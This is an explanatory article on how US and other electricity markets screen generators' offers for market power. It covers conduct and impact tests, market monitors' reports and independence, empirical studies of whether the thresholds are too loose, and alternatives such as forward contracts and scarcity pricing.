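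The impact test cannot catch every such mistake. If the rival plants broke down and the operator needed this one, the $75 offer would set the price. Re-clearing the market with the offer at $40 would show an impact of $35, over the $20 allowed, and the operator would force the plant to sell below cost. The test filters out errors that do not affect the price, but the expensive errors are the ones that do, and for those the seller has to rely on its right to correct the reference level beforehand or seek to recover its costs afterwards.

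The conduct test also protects sellers when prices rise steeply because supply is short or fuel is expensive. A seller whose offer is close to its reference level passes, however high the price goes. The operator therefore only has to decide whether an inflated offer caused a high price, not whether the price is too high.

### How often New England's operator intervenes

Operators rarely intervene. ISO New England's *Spring 2026 Quarterly Markets Report* (2026) counts interventions in asset hours, each of which is one generator online for one hour. From March to May 2026, about 500,000 asset hours were subject to mitigation. About 68,000 of them (13.6%) failed a structural test for market power, and the operator replaced offers in 178. If the operator had overridden every seller that failed the test, it would have intervened roughly 380 times as often.

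Nearly 59,000 of the structural failures were in constrained areas, mostly because a new transmission line from Quebec changed the flow of power and two older lines reached capacity more often. The owners of plants behind those lines gained local market power without doing anything, which is a good reason not to treat a structural failure as misconduct.

The rate of intervention varies a great deal from season to season:

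| | Spring 2025 | Winter 2026 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset hours subject to mitigation | 483,596 | 496,687 | 498,681 |
| Asset hours mitigated | 65 | 843 | 178 |
| Real-time intervals with a pivotal supplier | 25% | 13% | 25% |
| Average gas price per million BTU | $3.40 | $17.79 | $2.79 |

Mitigation was most common in the winter, even though there were fewer pivotal suppliers then. ISO New England's monitor points to fuel prices as the reason. In constrained areas, the conduct margin has a $25 ceiling, which is a small percentage of a high reference level. At the winter's average gas price, a plant burning 8 million BTU per megawatt-hour had a fuel cost of about $142, so an offer only 18% above that would exceed the margin. At the spring price, its fuel cost was about $22, and the offer would have to be 50% above that. Gas prices also move quickly in cold weather, and a seller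 that has not told the monitor what it is paying can fail the conduct test with an honest offer. Some of the 843 hours may therefore have been false alarms, in which honest offers failed both tests.

Monitors take the low totals as a sign that most sellers offer competitively and that the screens seldom interfere with them, but margins that are too loose would also produce low totals. The quarterly figures do not separate offers that passed the conduct test from those that failed it but passed the impact test, so they do not show how many false alarms the impact test prevented.

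### PJM's verdict for 2025

PJM's monitor, Monitoring Analytics, asks more broadly whether prices end up near the competitive level. In its *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026), it judged the structure of local energy markets "not competitive" because a few firms own most of the supply behind full transmission lines. It judged the structure of the market as a whole only partially competitive, and the day-ahead market failed a test for pivotal suppliers on 95.3% of days. It still found the energy market's results competitive, because the units that set the price mostly offered at or close to their marginal cost.

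Defenders of screening hope for this outcome, in which firms have the power to raise prices but prices stay near cost. The average real-time price in 2025 was $50.73 per megawatt-hour. In Monitoring Analytics' breakdown, markups above cost added $3.56 to that price and offers below cost subtracted $3.72, so the two nearly cancelled out. But the monitor also reported that some firms withheld economically, both routinely and when demand was high, and that their markups affected prices. It classed $6.35 of the average price as related to market power. That amount is within a cent of the sum of the net markup, the 10% allowance in cost-based offers, and the maintenance costs that sellers may include in those offers.

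PJM does not use conduct margins or New England's kind of impact test, so its record supports limits on offers in general more than the two-test design. The monitor also says that flaws in how PJM caps offers still let some owners exercise market power.

The monitor may also be biased, since it supplies inputs to the mitigation whose results it evaluates. But it does not always judge PJM's markets favorably. In the same report, it found PJM's capacity market uncompetitive in structure, conduct and results.

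### Who watches and who intervenes

FERC took up this conflict of interest in Order No. 719. A monitor that mitigates offers and then reports on how well the market is working is partly reporting on its own work, and a monitor that helps the operator run its tariff may become the operator's subordinate. FERC had proposed removing monitors from mitigation altogether. Most commenters on that part of the proposal objected. Some argued that the operator has the worse conflict, because it wants to keep its members happy and the largest can threaten to leave. Others said that monitors were better trained to spot market power, or that nobody had produced evidence of a problem.

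FERC's compromise depends on timing. Prospective mitigation changes an offer before or when the auction processes it, and so affects prices. The operator must normally do this itself, although the monitor may calculate the reference levels and other inputs. The operator may leave retrospective mitigation, such as correcting a bill afterwards, to the monitor. An operator with both an internal and an external monitor may let the internal one change offers if the external one reviews the quality of its work.

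The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) sets rules for the monitor's independence. The operator must give its monitor complete access to its market data, and may not alter the monitor's reports or dictate their conclusions. The monitor generally reports to the operator's board, excluding any managers who sit on it. Its staff may not trade in the market, and may not work for or hold a material financial interest in a firm that does. Once the monitor has referred a suspected violation to FERC, it must stop investigating unless FERC asks for more. The monitor must also report flaws in the market rules. Sellers may know those rules in advance, but the monitor must report a flaw only to the operator and FERC if wider publication could help firms exploit it.

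PJM's monitors were once its own employees and answered to its chief executive. In April 2007, a group of customers and an organization of state regulators filed complaints that PJM had interfered with the monitor's independence, as described in FERC's *Order on Offer of Settlement and Complaints* (2007). Under the settlement that FERC (2008) considered the next year, monitoring passed to Monitoring Analytics, a company formed by PJM's existing monitor, Joseph Bowring.

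The company has since complained to FERC that PJM, its client, was shutting it out of meetings between PJM's board and members, and it went to a federal appeals court after FERC denied the complaint in 2024. FERC unanimously denied another complaint, about PJM's handling of new data centers, according to NYSRC's *FERC Denies PJM IMM Large Loads Complaint* (2026). These disputes show that the monitor will oppose the operator in public but cannot make it do anything unless FERC agrees. Former monitors at the Southwest Power Pool also raised concerns about their independence, which RTO Insider's *Order 719* attributes partly to FERC's compromise.

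### Whether FERC may delegate the job

Congress requires FERC to ensure reasonable rates, and a reference level can become the price that everyone pays. If a private monitor sets that level, it may be exercising a power that belongs to FERC. This concern became pressing in 2004, when a federal appeals court ruled in *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* that, with a few exceptions, an agency may not delegate its decisions to outside bodies unless Congress authorizes it.

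Kelly and colleagues argued that monitors' discretion was lawful. They drew a test from that ruling and an earlier one: the agency must supply objective criteria, have a reasonable basis for giving an outsider discretion, and be able to review what the outsider does. They thought reference levels met the criteria because the levels had to reflect marginal cost. Monitors were independent experts who could act within the hour, whereas FERC could not hold a comment period and a vote on figures that change daily, and sellers could appeal. They also thought a monitor's personal judgment was very unlikely to set the price, because the operator would have to replace an offer with a level that the monitor had negotiated or estimated, and that offer would have to be the marginal one.

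This was a commissioner's defense of her own agency's practice, though she and her co-authors wrote in their own names. They conceded that PJM let sellers choose how to calculate their own caps, which gave an interested party a say in the price. They also conceded that buyers faced a heavy burden in contesting a reference level, because they could not see the confidential cost data behind it.

The division of duties between market monitor and grid operator is still in dispute. When PJM proposed to calculate offer caps for its capacity market independently of its monitor, a majority of FERC commissioners raised concerns, and a dissenting commissioner argued that Order No. 719 supported PJM.

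### Ontario's choice of the same method

Ontario's grid operator studied the screens in New York, New England and the Southwest Power Pool before adopting the method for its redesigned market. *Market Power Mitigation* (Tang, 2022), a memo to the panel reviewing the new rules, cited a "proven track record" in those markets but gave no figures. Tang wrote it three years before Ontario had any experience of its own with the method.

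The panel had asked why a seller should lose its whole offer when only one block fails. In New England, this practice adds to the penalty for asking too much. Ontario's operator defended it because its software requires each block to have a higher price than the last. Suppose a plant has reference levels of $40 for its first block and $45 for its second, and offers them at $55 and $100. If only the second block fails and the operator replaces only that price, the offer becomes $55 and $45, which the software cannot use. Partial replacement could also push an offer past the software's limit of 19 blocks.

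Tang describes two ways the operator could have avoided the problem. It could have made every seller divide its output at the same points as its reference levels, but that would have restricted how all sellers built their offers, including those that never failed a test. Or it could have written extra rules to repair the mixed offers, which would have slowed the calculations and produced prices that no longer matched anyone's costs. Instead, it let sellers shape their offers as they liked and replaced the whole of any offer that failed.

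## The case that the thresholds are too loose

Operators that test conduct and impact seldom replace an offer, which could mean that the screen deters sellers or that it is too lax to matter. Suppose a plant has a reference level of $40 and a conduct limit of $140. Its owner might want to ask $300 but ask $139 to stay within the limit, or might ask $60 whatever the limit was. The rule deters the owner only in the first case, but the operator records no mitigation in either, so the number of interventions cannot show whether the screen deters sellers.

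Fusar Bassini and colleagues tried to distinguish between the two explanations by examining the offers. They write that operators have kept the same thresholds since the early 2000s without checking them against data. Previous researchers had studied automated mitigation mostly through simulations and laboratory experiments, and the team knew of no earlier causal estimate from real offers.

### Offers on either side of the trigger

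In New England, a seller is treated as pivotal and faces a conduct limit when its residual supplier index falls below 1. Market power grows gradually, so a seller at 0.99 has almost the same power over the price as a seller at 1.01, but only the seller at 0.99 faces the limit. If sellers respond to the limit, their offers should be lower just below 1 than just above it. Comparing the two groups' offers is called a regression discontinuity design.

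The team applied it to real-time offers from New England and New York, using 2019 data. For each generating unit and hour, they took the highest price in the offer, because one failing block can cost the seller its whole offer. They then fitted this equation:

highest price = a + b × screened + c × distance + d × (distance × screened) + e × reference level + f × gas price

"Screened" is 1 if the index is past the cutoff and 0 otherwise, and "distance" is how far the index is from the cutoff. The terms with c and d allow offers to change gradually with market power on each side of the cutoff, so b measures the sudden change where screening begins. The main version used only the roughly 730,000 offers made when the seller's index was between 0.8 and 1.2.

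Congestion triggers New York's screen, so the cutoff there was a shadow price of $0.04. Because public data do not show where each unit is, the team used the previous hour's average shadow price across the state, weighted by each area's demand. It kept about 474,000 offers from hours when that average was within $3 of the cutoff.

### How much offers changed

In each market as a whole, sellers' top offers fell by $1 or $2 per megawatt-hour when screening began, but none of the estimates was statistically significant. Brackets show the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of each estimate.

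| Version | New England | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Main | −$1.10 (0.66) | −$0.96 (2.03) |
| Allowing for uncertainty about screening | −$1.44 (0.82) | −$0.80 (2.12) |
| Wider range around the cutoff | −$0.66 (1.28) | −$2.07 (1.06) |

The true effect probably lies within about two standard errors of the estimate. For New England's main version, that range runs from a cut of about $2.40 to an increase of about $0.20, so a large average response at the cutoff is unlikely. New York's range, from a cut of $5 to an increase of $3, is too wide to support much of a conclusion.

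The New York results were also not robust. The estimate changed from negative to positive when the team used current instead of lagged congestion, or added a squared term to the equation. The New England estimate stayed negative, but it shrank to −$0.08 when the team halved the range around the cutoff.

An average can hide firms that respond strongly, so the team also ran the analysis separately for each bidder.

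| | New England | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Bidders analyzed | 74 | 75 |
| Significant change, main version | 26 (35%) | 17 (23%) |
| Significant change, allowing for uncertainty | 24 (32%) | 10 (13%) |
| Significant change, wider range | 40 (54%) | 15 (20%) |
| Median change among these bidders, main version | −$4.39 | −$8.64 |
| Median change, allowing for uncertainty | −$5.03 | −$9.87 |
| Median change, wider range | −$2.62 | −$4.58 |

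According to the paper's abstract, 30–40% of bidders in each market respond, but only New England's figures support that. Chance alone would produce only about four significant results in each market, so some bidders probably do respond. The size of their response is less certain, because selecting only the significant results tends to exaggerate it. Among all the bidders analyzed, the median change in the main version was −$0.64 in New England and −$0.11 in New York.

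The New England firms that responded appear to be avoiding a penalty. Most of them lowered their offers, and their median capacity was 244 MW, against 99 MW for the whole sample. Large firms are pivotal more often and have more reason to learn when they are. In New York, at least a quarter of the bidders with significant changes in the main version raised their top offers by $8.60 or more when screening began, which is hard to explain as deterrence.

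### Why a missing effect is hard to interpret

Fusar Bassini and colleagues see two possible explanations for the lack of a market-wide response. Either sellers have no market power worth restraining, which would make the screen unnecessary, or they do and the limits are too loose to restrain them. The researchers favor the second explanation, but the pricing study they cite covers Germany during its energy crisis, which is weak evidence about New England in 2019.

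Errors in the data could also hide a real response. Reference levels are confidential, so the team estimated them from each unit's offers over the previous 90 days, whereas operators may use costs or market prices. The team also calculated the residual supplier index from demand forecasts and found a pivotal supplier in about 12% of hours, compared with the official 17%. Small errors put some offers near the cutoff on the wrong side, which makes the difference between the two sides look smaller.

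Another problem in New York is that the statewide congestion average can be high when a particular plant's area has no congestion. New York City always counts as congested, so screening of its sellers is always on. A single unit's offers can also appear under more than 15 anonymous bidder codes, which makes it hard to follow one firm's strategy.

Even with perfect data, the design could detect only deterrence that starts and stops with the screen. Sellers cannot be sure when a screen is active, so a cautious firm might stay under its limit all the time. Its offers would then show no change at the cutoff, even though the limit constrained all of them. The team therefore goes too far in concluding that successful deterrence cannot explain the lack of mitigation.

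### A simulation of tighter rules

The team also simulated New England's real-time market for the 8,493 hours of 2019 that had neither congestion nor mitigation. Their model stacked the actual offers from cheapest to most expensive until they met demand, then applied different versions of the screen. The model included only the general test for pivotal suppliers, not the tighter one for constrained areas. Baseline prices were typically within $5 of the real ones.

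| Version of the screen | Conduct margin (lower of) | Impact margin (lower of) | Hours mitigated | Average price cut in those hours | Buyers' gain for the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current rules | 300%, $100 | 200%, $100 | 0 | – | – |
| Tighter conduct | 150%, $50 | 200%, $100 | 15 | $39 | $9.6 million |
| Tighter impact | 300%, $100 | 150%, $50 | 5 | $23 | $1.7 million |
| Both somewhat tighter | 200%, $75 | 175%, $90 | 15 | $35 | $8.6 million |
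| No pivotal test | 300%, $100 | 200%, $100 | 32 | $65 | $31.4 million |

Under the current rules, at least one supplier was pivotal in 16.3% of the hours, and offers failed the conduct test in 9.7%, but none raised the price enough to fail the impact test. The conduct test failures make it less likely that firms always stayed under their limits out of caution. However, the limits in the model come from estimated reference levels, and firms make some very high offers only to signal that part of a plant cannot run.

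Dropping the pivotal test had the largest effect. New England's design relies on rivals to undercut a seller that is not pivotal, but in the simulation such sellers' offers raised prices beyond the impact margin in 32 hours. An operator that only tightened its margins would still not mitigate those offers.

In the simulation, tighter rules triggered interventions only in November and December, when an unusual amount of capacity was out of service. Removing the pivotal test lowered the year's average price by only about 1%, from $31.35 to $31.07. Buyers would probably save less in a year without so many outages.

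The model behind these gains assumes that firms would not adapt their offers to tighter limits. Suppose a plant with a $40 reference level offers at $120 and sets the price. Tighter conduct margins would lower its limit from $140 to $90. If the offer also fails the impact test, the model cuts it to $40. But an owner who knew the new limit could offer at $90 and keep most of the markup, as informed bidders do in other researchers' simulations. Tighter limits could also lead firms to lower offers that the model does not change, so the actual gain could be larger or smaller.

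### New England's own doubts

ISO New England's internal market monitor, which administers the region's screens, shares the concern. It wrote in the *2022 Annual Markets Report* (2023) that the thresholds allow "considerable latitude" and have been in place for years "with little empirical support". It recommended testing them against past offers and simulated withholding.

The monitor measured how much capacity pivotal suppliers offered at more than 10% above marginal cost in 2022. The monthly average ranged from 100 to 600 MW, and every month had at least one five-minute interval with more than 1,000 MW. The monthly average for offers that exceeded the actual conduct limit was only 10 to 200 MW, so most of the marked-up capacity was within the rules.

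The monitor's most striking example is from shortly after 5 p.m. on June 13, 2022, when the supply margin was only 24 MW, so almost any seller of significant size was pivotal. More than ten pivotal suppliers had offers over 10% above marginal cost. Those offers covered more than 2,000 MW and averaged 43% above cost. Seven suppliers had offers more than 50% above cost. None failed the conduct test. For a plant that costs $60 per MWh to run, a 43% markup would produce an offer of about $86, well below the limit of $160.

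These figures show how much room the rules leave for offers above cost, but they do not measure how much sellers gained from it. An offer above cost may not affect the price, and the monitor did not estimate what the price would have been that afternoon if every seller had offered at cost.

### The monitors' replies

Three years later, the same monitor found little sign that sellers were using the room the thresholds leave them to raise prices. It measured the real-time markup, the percentage by which actual offers raised prices above what they would have been if every seller had offered at marginal cost. ISO New England's *2025 Annual Markets Report* (2026) gives the yearly figures.

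| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals with a pivotal supplier | 18.0% | 24.9% | 37.3% | 33.3% | 32.6% |
| Real-time markup | 0.2% | −1.7% | −3.6% | 6.8% | 5.9% |

The markup was lowest in 2023, the year with the most pivotal suppliers, whereas it should have risen with market power if sellers had been exploiting loose limits. The monitor found no significant correlation between hourly markups and how tight supply was in 2025, although a few days had both high markups and tight supply. It estimated that sellers economically withheld only 1.3% of capacity on average, and no more than usual when reserves were low.

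The 1.3% is consistent with the 2,000 MW of marked-up offers in June 2022, because the monitor counts capacity as withheld only if it would have been profitable at the market price but its owner offered it at a higher price. The monitor does not count a plant that offers above cost and still runs.

This is the best evidence that the market was competitive despite the loose thresholds, but one of the monitor's comparisons is weak. The monitor notes that the average markup was below 10%, the tightest threshold in its rules. That threshold applies to plants that the operator needs for reliability or dispatches by hand, not to the pivotal suppliers in dispute. The yearly average can also be low even if some hours were expensive.

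New England's external monitor, Potomac Economics, broadly agrees. Its *2025 State of the Market Report* (Potomac Economics, 2026) calls the mitigation measures generally effective and finds little evidence that suppliers exercised market power. It estimates that sellers lost especially little profitable output to high offers in the hours of highest demand. However, the estimate counts output only if the plant's cost was at least $25 per megawatt-hour below the market price, so it would miss smaller markups. Potomac also warns that firms may still have an incentive to use market power below the thresholds.

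Both monitors still want a review. They point out that mergers have created larger portfolios, while plant closures and lower imports from Canada have left less spare supply. The operator has not taken up the proposal, which the internal monitor listed in 2026 as "Not in the scope of the ISO's current work plan". The internal monitor also judged that the underlying problem was growing.

Potomac Economics (2025) also found that New York's energy markets performed competitively in the third quarter of 2025. NYISO must bring abuse that falls below its thresholds to FERC, which partly guards against margins that are too loose.

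### Setting the margins with data

Fusar Bassini and colleagues suggest that regulators could use simulations like theirs to choose margins that achieve a given gain for buyers or limit the hours in which the operator intervenes. Such a simulation would need to include both firms that learn the new limits and a penalty that shrinks as the margin does.

In New England, the number of interventions depends on more than the threshold. The operator's tightest margin, 10%, applies both to plants it dispatches by hand and to plants it runs for local reliability. In 2025 it mitigated 19% of the asset hours with manual dispatch (210 of 1,106), but only about 1% of those for local reliability. The general test for pivotal suppliers, which has a much wider margin, led to mitigation in 31 of roughly 60,000 asset hours.

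Even the general test has produced serious mistakes. On December 24, 2022, it led the operator to replace offers from nine plants in one company's portfolio over several hours. Potomac Economics judged that mitigation inappropriate and found that it significantly affected the market. Lower margins alone would not prevent such errors and could add to them.

According to Potomac Economics, the operator set its margins too tight in a newer market, the day-ahead market for reserves that New England has run since March 2025. A seller receives a payment in advance and owes money back if the real-time price of energy rises above a set level. The conduct test compares the seller's offer with the amount it can expect to owe, which is often $1 per megawatt-hour or less, so an offer slightly above $2 can fail. The amount actually owed is frequently above $20, so a careful seller may reasonably want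 more than $2 to take that risk.

The impact margin in this market can be as low as $1.50. Mitigation has been far more frequent than in the energy market, often when demand was low or moderate, and it has fallen disproportionately on small suppliers that are unlikely to have market power. The operator has proposed a minimum impact margin of $3.

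## The case that screening does harm and incentives should change instead

Critics who find the thresholds too loose would keep the screens and tighten the thresholds. Others object to screening itself, arguing that replacing high offers holds prices below what plants need to cover their costs, which discourages investment. Some would rather reduce what a firm gains from a high price, so that it has less reason to submit high offers.

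### Scarcity prices and fixed costs

A power plant's owner must pay for construction, staff and maintenance whether or not the plant runs. Most plants earn money toward these fixed costs when a plant that is more expensive to run sets the price. The most expensive plant, usually a gas "peaker" that runs only when demand is highest, cannot earn money this way. If the price never exceeds its running cost, it earns nothing toward its fixed costs, and nobody would build it.

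Scarcity pricing is the usual answer to how plants recover their fixed costs. When supply runs short, the price rises above every plant's running cost, toward what customers would pay to avoid a blackout. Suppose a peaker has fixed costs of $60,000 per megawatt a year and costs $100 per megawatt-hour to run. It breaks even if the price reaches $3,100 for 20 hours a year. Under New England's general margins, a pivotal owner could offer the plant's power at no more than $200 without risking mitigation. If that offer set the price, the plant would need 600 hours a year at $200 to break even.

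In a shortage, nearly every seller is pivotal, so an offer that reflects scarcity looks much like one that exploits market power. Critics can also argue that intervention could do harm even if operators rarely intervene. A peaker recovers most of its fixed costs in a few dozen hours, so a limit that applies only in those hours could remove most of its income.

Markets that FERC oversees also have an offer cap separate from the screens. Wolak puts it at $1,000 per megawatt-hour, or a plant's verified cost up to $2,000. At $1,000, the peaker in the example would need 67 hours to break even.

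### What laboratory markets showed

*An experimental analysis of the effects of automated mitigation procedures* (Kiesling and Wilson, 2007) tested how automated mitigation affects investment in a laboratory market. Participants acted as power suppliers and chose how much capacity to build. The experiment compared markets with and without automated mitigation, under different incentives to use market power.

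Mitigation did not change overall investment, which counts against the critics' main fear, but it did not lower long-run prices either. New capacity had the largest effect on those prices, and participants manipulated the price that triggered the procedure. This manipulation may help explain both results, since a screen that sellers can evade takes little money from them and so gives them little reason to build less.

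*An experimental test of automatic mitigation of wholesale electricity prices* (Shawhan, Messer and colleagues, 2011) studied a screen that compares each offer with the unit's own accepted offers from recent uncongested periods. The procedure worked only in some conditions, although a blog post about the experiment was titled *An Experimental Test of Automated Market Power Mitigation Finds the Procedures Work*. Prices stayed close to marginal cost when sellers had little market power in uncongested periods. When sellers had a lot of market power in those periods, they gradually raised the price well above cost.

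Both experiments are weak evidence about real investment, because an investor in a power plant has to guess what the rules and prices will be for decades.

### Paying for capacity in other ways

Defenders of screening reply that plants can recover their fixed costs without inflating their offers. One way is to add money to the energy price when reserves run low, as Texas did with an operating reserve demand curve. The amount added depended on the level of reserves, not on sellers' offers, so screening offers did not remove it.

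*Overview of 2025 State of the Market Report for ERCOT* (McDonald, 2026) shows how much these payments can vary. McDonald directs the independent monitor of ERCOT, the Texas grid operator. The last column below is the product of the two before it, and estimates what a plant would have earned from the addition if it had run in all of those hours.

| Year | Hours with an addition | Average addition per MWh | Approximate income per MW |
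|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 612 | $91.75 | $56,000 |
| 2022 | 1,458 | $36.90 | $54,000 |
| 2023 | 773 | $12.12 | $9,400 |
| 2024 | 161 | $11.07 | $1,800 |
| 2025 | 57 | $2.26 | $130 |

The payments would nearly have covered the example peaker's fixed costs in 2021 but contributed almost nothing in 2025. Some of that decline is intended. Texas had added a lot of solar power and storage, and average reserves had grown from about 5,000 MW in 2016–2022 to over 11,000 MW, so it had little need to pay for more capacity. But McDonald also blames ERCOT for holding excessive reserves, which lowers energy prices. ERCOT responds that it needs a larger reserve because solar and wind output is unreliable and batteries run down. In December 2025, Texas replaced the curve with separate ones for each type of reserve, which have added very little to prices since.

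The Texas monitor's *2024 State of the Market Report* says that steps operators take outside the market, such as ordering plants to run, interfere with the prices that guide investment. A plant's income can therefore fall short for reasons unrelated to the screening of offers.

Most other US operators have capacity payments, which compensate plants for being available. Wolak says operators base the maximum payment on the estimated fixed cost of a peaking plant. They reason that offer caps and mitigation prevent the plant from recovering that cost in the energy market. He objects that this assumes sellers have no significant market power left in the energy market. If they do, buyers can pay the same fixed costs twice, through the capacity payment and through marked-up energy prices. Market power was also a problem within early capacity markets in the eastern US, where the price was close to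 zero in months when no supplier was pivotal, and a pivotal supplier could charge any price in other months.

The screens' tolerance margins also help plants recover fixed costs, as the Midcontinent ISO intended with its margin for narrow constrained areas. But an old plant whose owner paid off its construction long ago may mark up its offers by as much as a new one.

### How replacing offers can shift market power

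Another possible harm comes from running two auctions for the same power. Large buyers can split their purchases between the day-ahead and real-time markets, so a screen in one changes how everyone behaves in the other. California's operator found uncompetitive offers in about 2% of hours and proposed system-wide mitigation for each market separately. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2023) modeled the possible effects in *Market Power Mitigation in Two-stage Electricity Markets*.

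In the model, the operator replaces every generator's offer in one of the two auctions with a default bid based on estimated cost. Generators maximize their profit across both auctions. Buyers need a fixed total amount of power and divide it between the auctions to minimize their bills.

If the operator replaces only real-time offers, nobody can influence the real-time price, which depends on costs and total demand. In the day-ahead auction, generators raise their offers and buyers purchase less, until all demand has moved to real time. Under the model's rules, a buyer could then return to the empty day-ahead auction and pay nothing. Generators would then raise their offers again, so the market never reaches a stable outcome. A second version, *Intercept Function and Quantity Bidding in Two-stage Electricity Market* (2023), changes the form of the offers and does reach one, but all the power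 still sells in real time. Operators would not want this, since most trade is now day-ahead.

Replacing only day-ahead offers gives market power to the buyers. Suppose there are five identical generators and one buyer that needs 1,000 MW for an hour, and the competitive price is $50. With the settings that Bansal and colleagues use for their own illustrations, the formulas in the second version give these results:

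| | Day-ahead purchase | Real-time purchase | Average price | Generators' total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Any split, at $50 | Any split, at $50 | $50 | $25,000 |
| No mitigation | 194 MW at $60.48 | 806 MW at $60.08 | $60.16 | $35,160 |
| Day-ahead offers replaced | 600 MW at $30 | 400 MW at $55 | $40 | $15,000 |

The buyer gains because generators can no longer protect themselves in the day-ahead auction. Each extra megawatt requires more expensive production, so buying only 600 MW keeps the day-ahead price at $30. The generators mark up their real-time offers, but the buyer pays that higher price on only 400 MW. Mitigation has moved the price from $10 above the competitive level to $10 below it. Competition among buyers weakens their power, and with ten equal buyers the average price is about $46.70.

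*Counterfactual analysis of default bid market power mitigation strategies* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds uncertain demand and warns that mitigation can increase market power, especially when participants differ in how much risk they accept. It still finds that replacing offers day-ahead, or in both auctions, restrains generators better than replacing them only in real time. The warning therefore applies to particular designs. Real screens also replace only offers that fail their tests, and the model has no financial traders, who could profit by buying at $30 and selling at $55 until the price gap closed.

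### Forward contracts

A screen leaves a firm wanting a high price and limits its means of getting one. Wolak's preferred remedy for market power across a whole system is the fixed-price forward contract, which gives the firm less reason to want a high price. The firm agrees months or years ahead to sell a set quantity at a set price. Wolak writes its profit in a given hour, before fixed costs, as

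profit = (contract price − cost) × contract quantity + (output − contract quantity) × (market price − cost)

The firm settled the first part when it signed the contract, so the market price affects only the second part.

The firm in the earlier example has 1,000 MW of capacity that costs $30 per megawatt-hour to run. By withholding 100 MW, it raised the price from $50 to $80 and its profit from $20,000 to $45,000 an hour. If it had already sold 900 MW by contract at $50, running all its plants would earn it $18,000 from the contract and $2,000 from the other 100 MW, the same $20,000 as before. If it withheld 100 MW, it would have nothing left to sell at $80 and would earn only $18,000. With the contract, withholding 100 MW would therefore reduce its hourly profit by $2,000 instead of raising it by $25,000. If it withheld 200 MW, it would also have to buy 100 MW at the inflated price to fulfil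 the contract.

The firm would still benefit if the price rose for some other reason, but only on 100 MW. To profit from withholding 50 MW, it would have to push the price up by more than $20, compared with $1.05 without the contract.

A contract can have a wider effect when rivals have signed contracts too. Those rivals also have little to gain from a high price, so they offer power at close to cost and replace the power that one firm withholds. Wolak thinks California would very probably have avoided its crisis if contracts had covered enough of the state's demand.

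However, a firm with a contract still has a strong incentive to raise its price if the system needs more from it than it has sold in advance. Suppose the operator cannot meet demand without 950 MW from this firm. The firm could ask $1,000 for the 50 of those megawatts not covered by the contract and earn $48,500 on them, compared with $2,000 from running everything at $50. Wolak therefore recommends contracts to address market power across the whole system but considers automatic screens necessary for local market power.

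Buyers also have to sign contracts early, because a buyer that waits until the year before delivery can choose only among existing plants, whose owners can demand a price that reflects their market power. Wolak recommends contracting two to three years ahead, when companies that have not yet built plants can compete. The prospect of very high prices gives retailers a reason to buy that far ahead. He notes that where low offer caps remove that prospect, some regulators require retailers to cover a percentage of future demand with contracts.

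Australia's experience shows that contracts may be hard to get. According to the Australian Energy Regulator's *Wholesale electricity market performance report 2026*, some companies said in 2022 that they were selling fewer contracts because of coal plant closures, unreliable plants and uncertain fuel costs. Contract trading has since recovered, but five companies account for most of the reported volume among energy firms.

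### Smaller firms and responsive customers

Divestiture, in which regulators make a firm sell some of its plants, reduces the incentive to withhold much as a forward contract does. If ten owners each had 100 of the 1,000 MW, an owner that withheld 50 MW would need the price to rise by more than $20 to profit, just like the firm with 900 MW under contract. Divestiture lasts longer because nobody has to renew it. But it cannot create competition behind a full transmission line if the area has only one plant, and dividing a monopoly among too few firms leaves them with market power. The British government split its state-owned generating monopoly in England and Wales into three companies, and Wolak cites later research showing that the two largest owners used the market's rules to raise prices.

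Demand response works by making high offers lose sales. In the withholding example, the price rose because the operator had to replace 100 MW. If customers cut their use by 100 MW as soon as the price began to rise, the operator would not need to replace it and the firm would lose $2,000.

Customers need meters that record when they use power, timely price information, and a bill that falls when they cut back while prices are high. Low price caps weaken the incentive to cut back. At a cap of $250 per megawatt-hour, a household saves 25 cents by using one kilowatt-hour less, which is a large reduction for a single hour. Some programs instead pay customers for using less than an estimate of what they would otherwise have used. Wolak considers this inferior to letting customers buy power a day ahead and sell back what they do not use, which requires no estimate.

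### Texas, Europe and Australia

Texas has no capacity market and depends on high energy prices to attract new plants. It already mitigates local market power, and its market monitor recommends doing so across zones and the whole system as well. In *ERCOT Staff Response to IMM 2024 State of the Market Report*, Collins (2025), ERCOT worries that replacing offers across the system would interfere with scarcity pricing, and it doubts that zonal screens would add much to the local ones. Regulators are studying the monitor's proposal to abolish the "small fish" rule, which protects small generators from findings of market power.

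Other places put more weight on investigations and penalties after the event. According to *International Perspectives on Electricity Market Monitoring and Market Power Mitigation*, the choice seems to depend on the market's design, including whether it pays for capacity and whether trade goes through a central auction. The European Union bans market manipulation and leaves investigations mainly to national regulators. European operators have designated some plants in advance as having local market power. Wolak argues that such lists miss many cases because almost any owner can gain market power under the right conditions.

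Prices in Australia's main electricity market can rise to 23,200 Australian dollars per megawatt-hour. By law, regulators consider whether prices reflect costs over the long term, so a firm can have substantial market power at times without the market failing the test. The Australian Energy Regulator found no sign of sustained market power across the market in 2025. Prices fell in every region that year, and battery capacity rose from 2.2 to 6.1 gigawatts. Large firms were still pivotal at times, particularly in Queensland and during the evening peak.

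Monitoring after the event is also becoming harder. Australian firms changed their offers 73 million times in 2025, up from 5.4 million in 2020, mainly because they had automated their bidding. The regulator warns of manipulation and collusion and is investing in better tools to analyze the data.

Australia does have one automatic limit besides the price cap. If prices add up to more than a set total over a period, a much lower cap takes effect. In May 2024, coal plants' revised offers helped trigger the lower cap in New South Wales, where it lasted about a week.

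### Alberta's revenue trigger

The Canadian province of Alberta has a similar limit, based on a plant's income instead of the price. Like Texas, it has no capacity payments, and its policy has been to tolerate some market power because the resulting profits attract new plants. Prices averaged C$162.46 per megawatt-hour in 2022 and C$133.63 in 2023. The government introduced two temporary measures in July 2024.

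The first is an offer cap that takes effect only after prices have been high for some time. Each hour, the operator calculates what a standard gas plant would have earned so far that month. If the total exceeds one-sixth of the plant's annual fixed costs (two months' worth), the cap applies for the rest of the month. It limits gas plants' offers to $125 or 25 times the daily gas price, whichever is higher. Firms that control less than 5% of the market are exempt.

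Under the second measure, which deals with physical withholding, the operator orders slow-starting plants to come online when it expects spare supply to fall below 932 MW.

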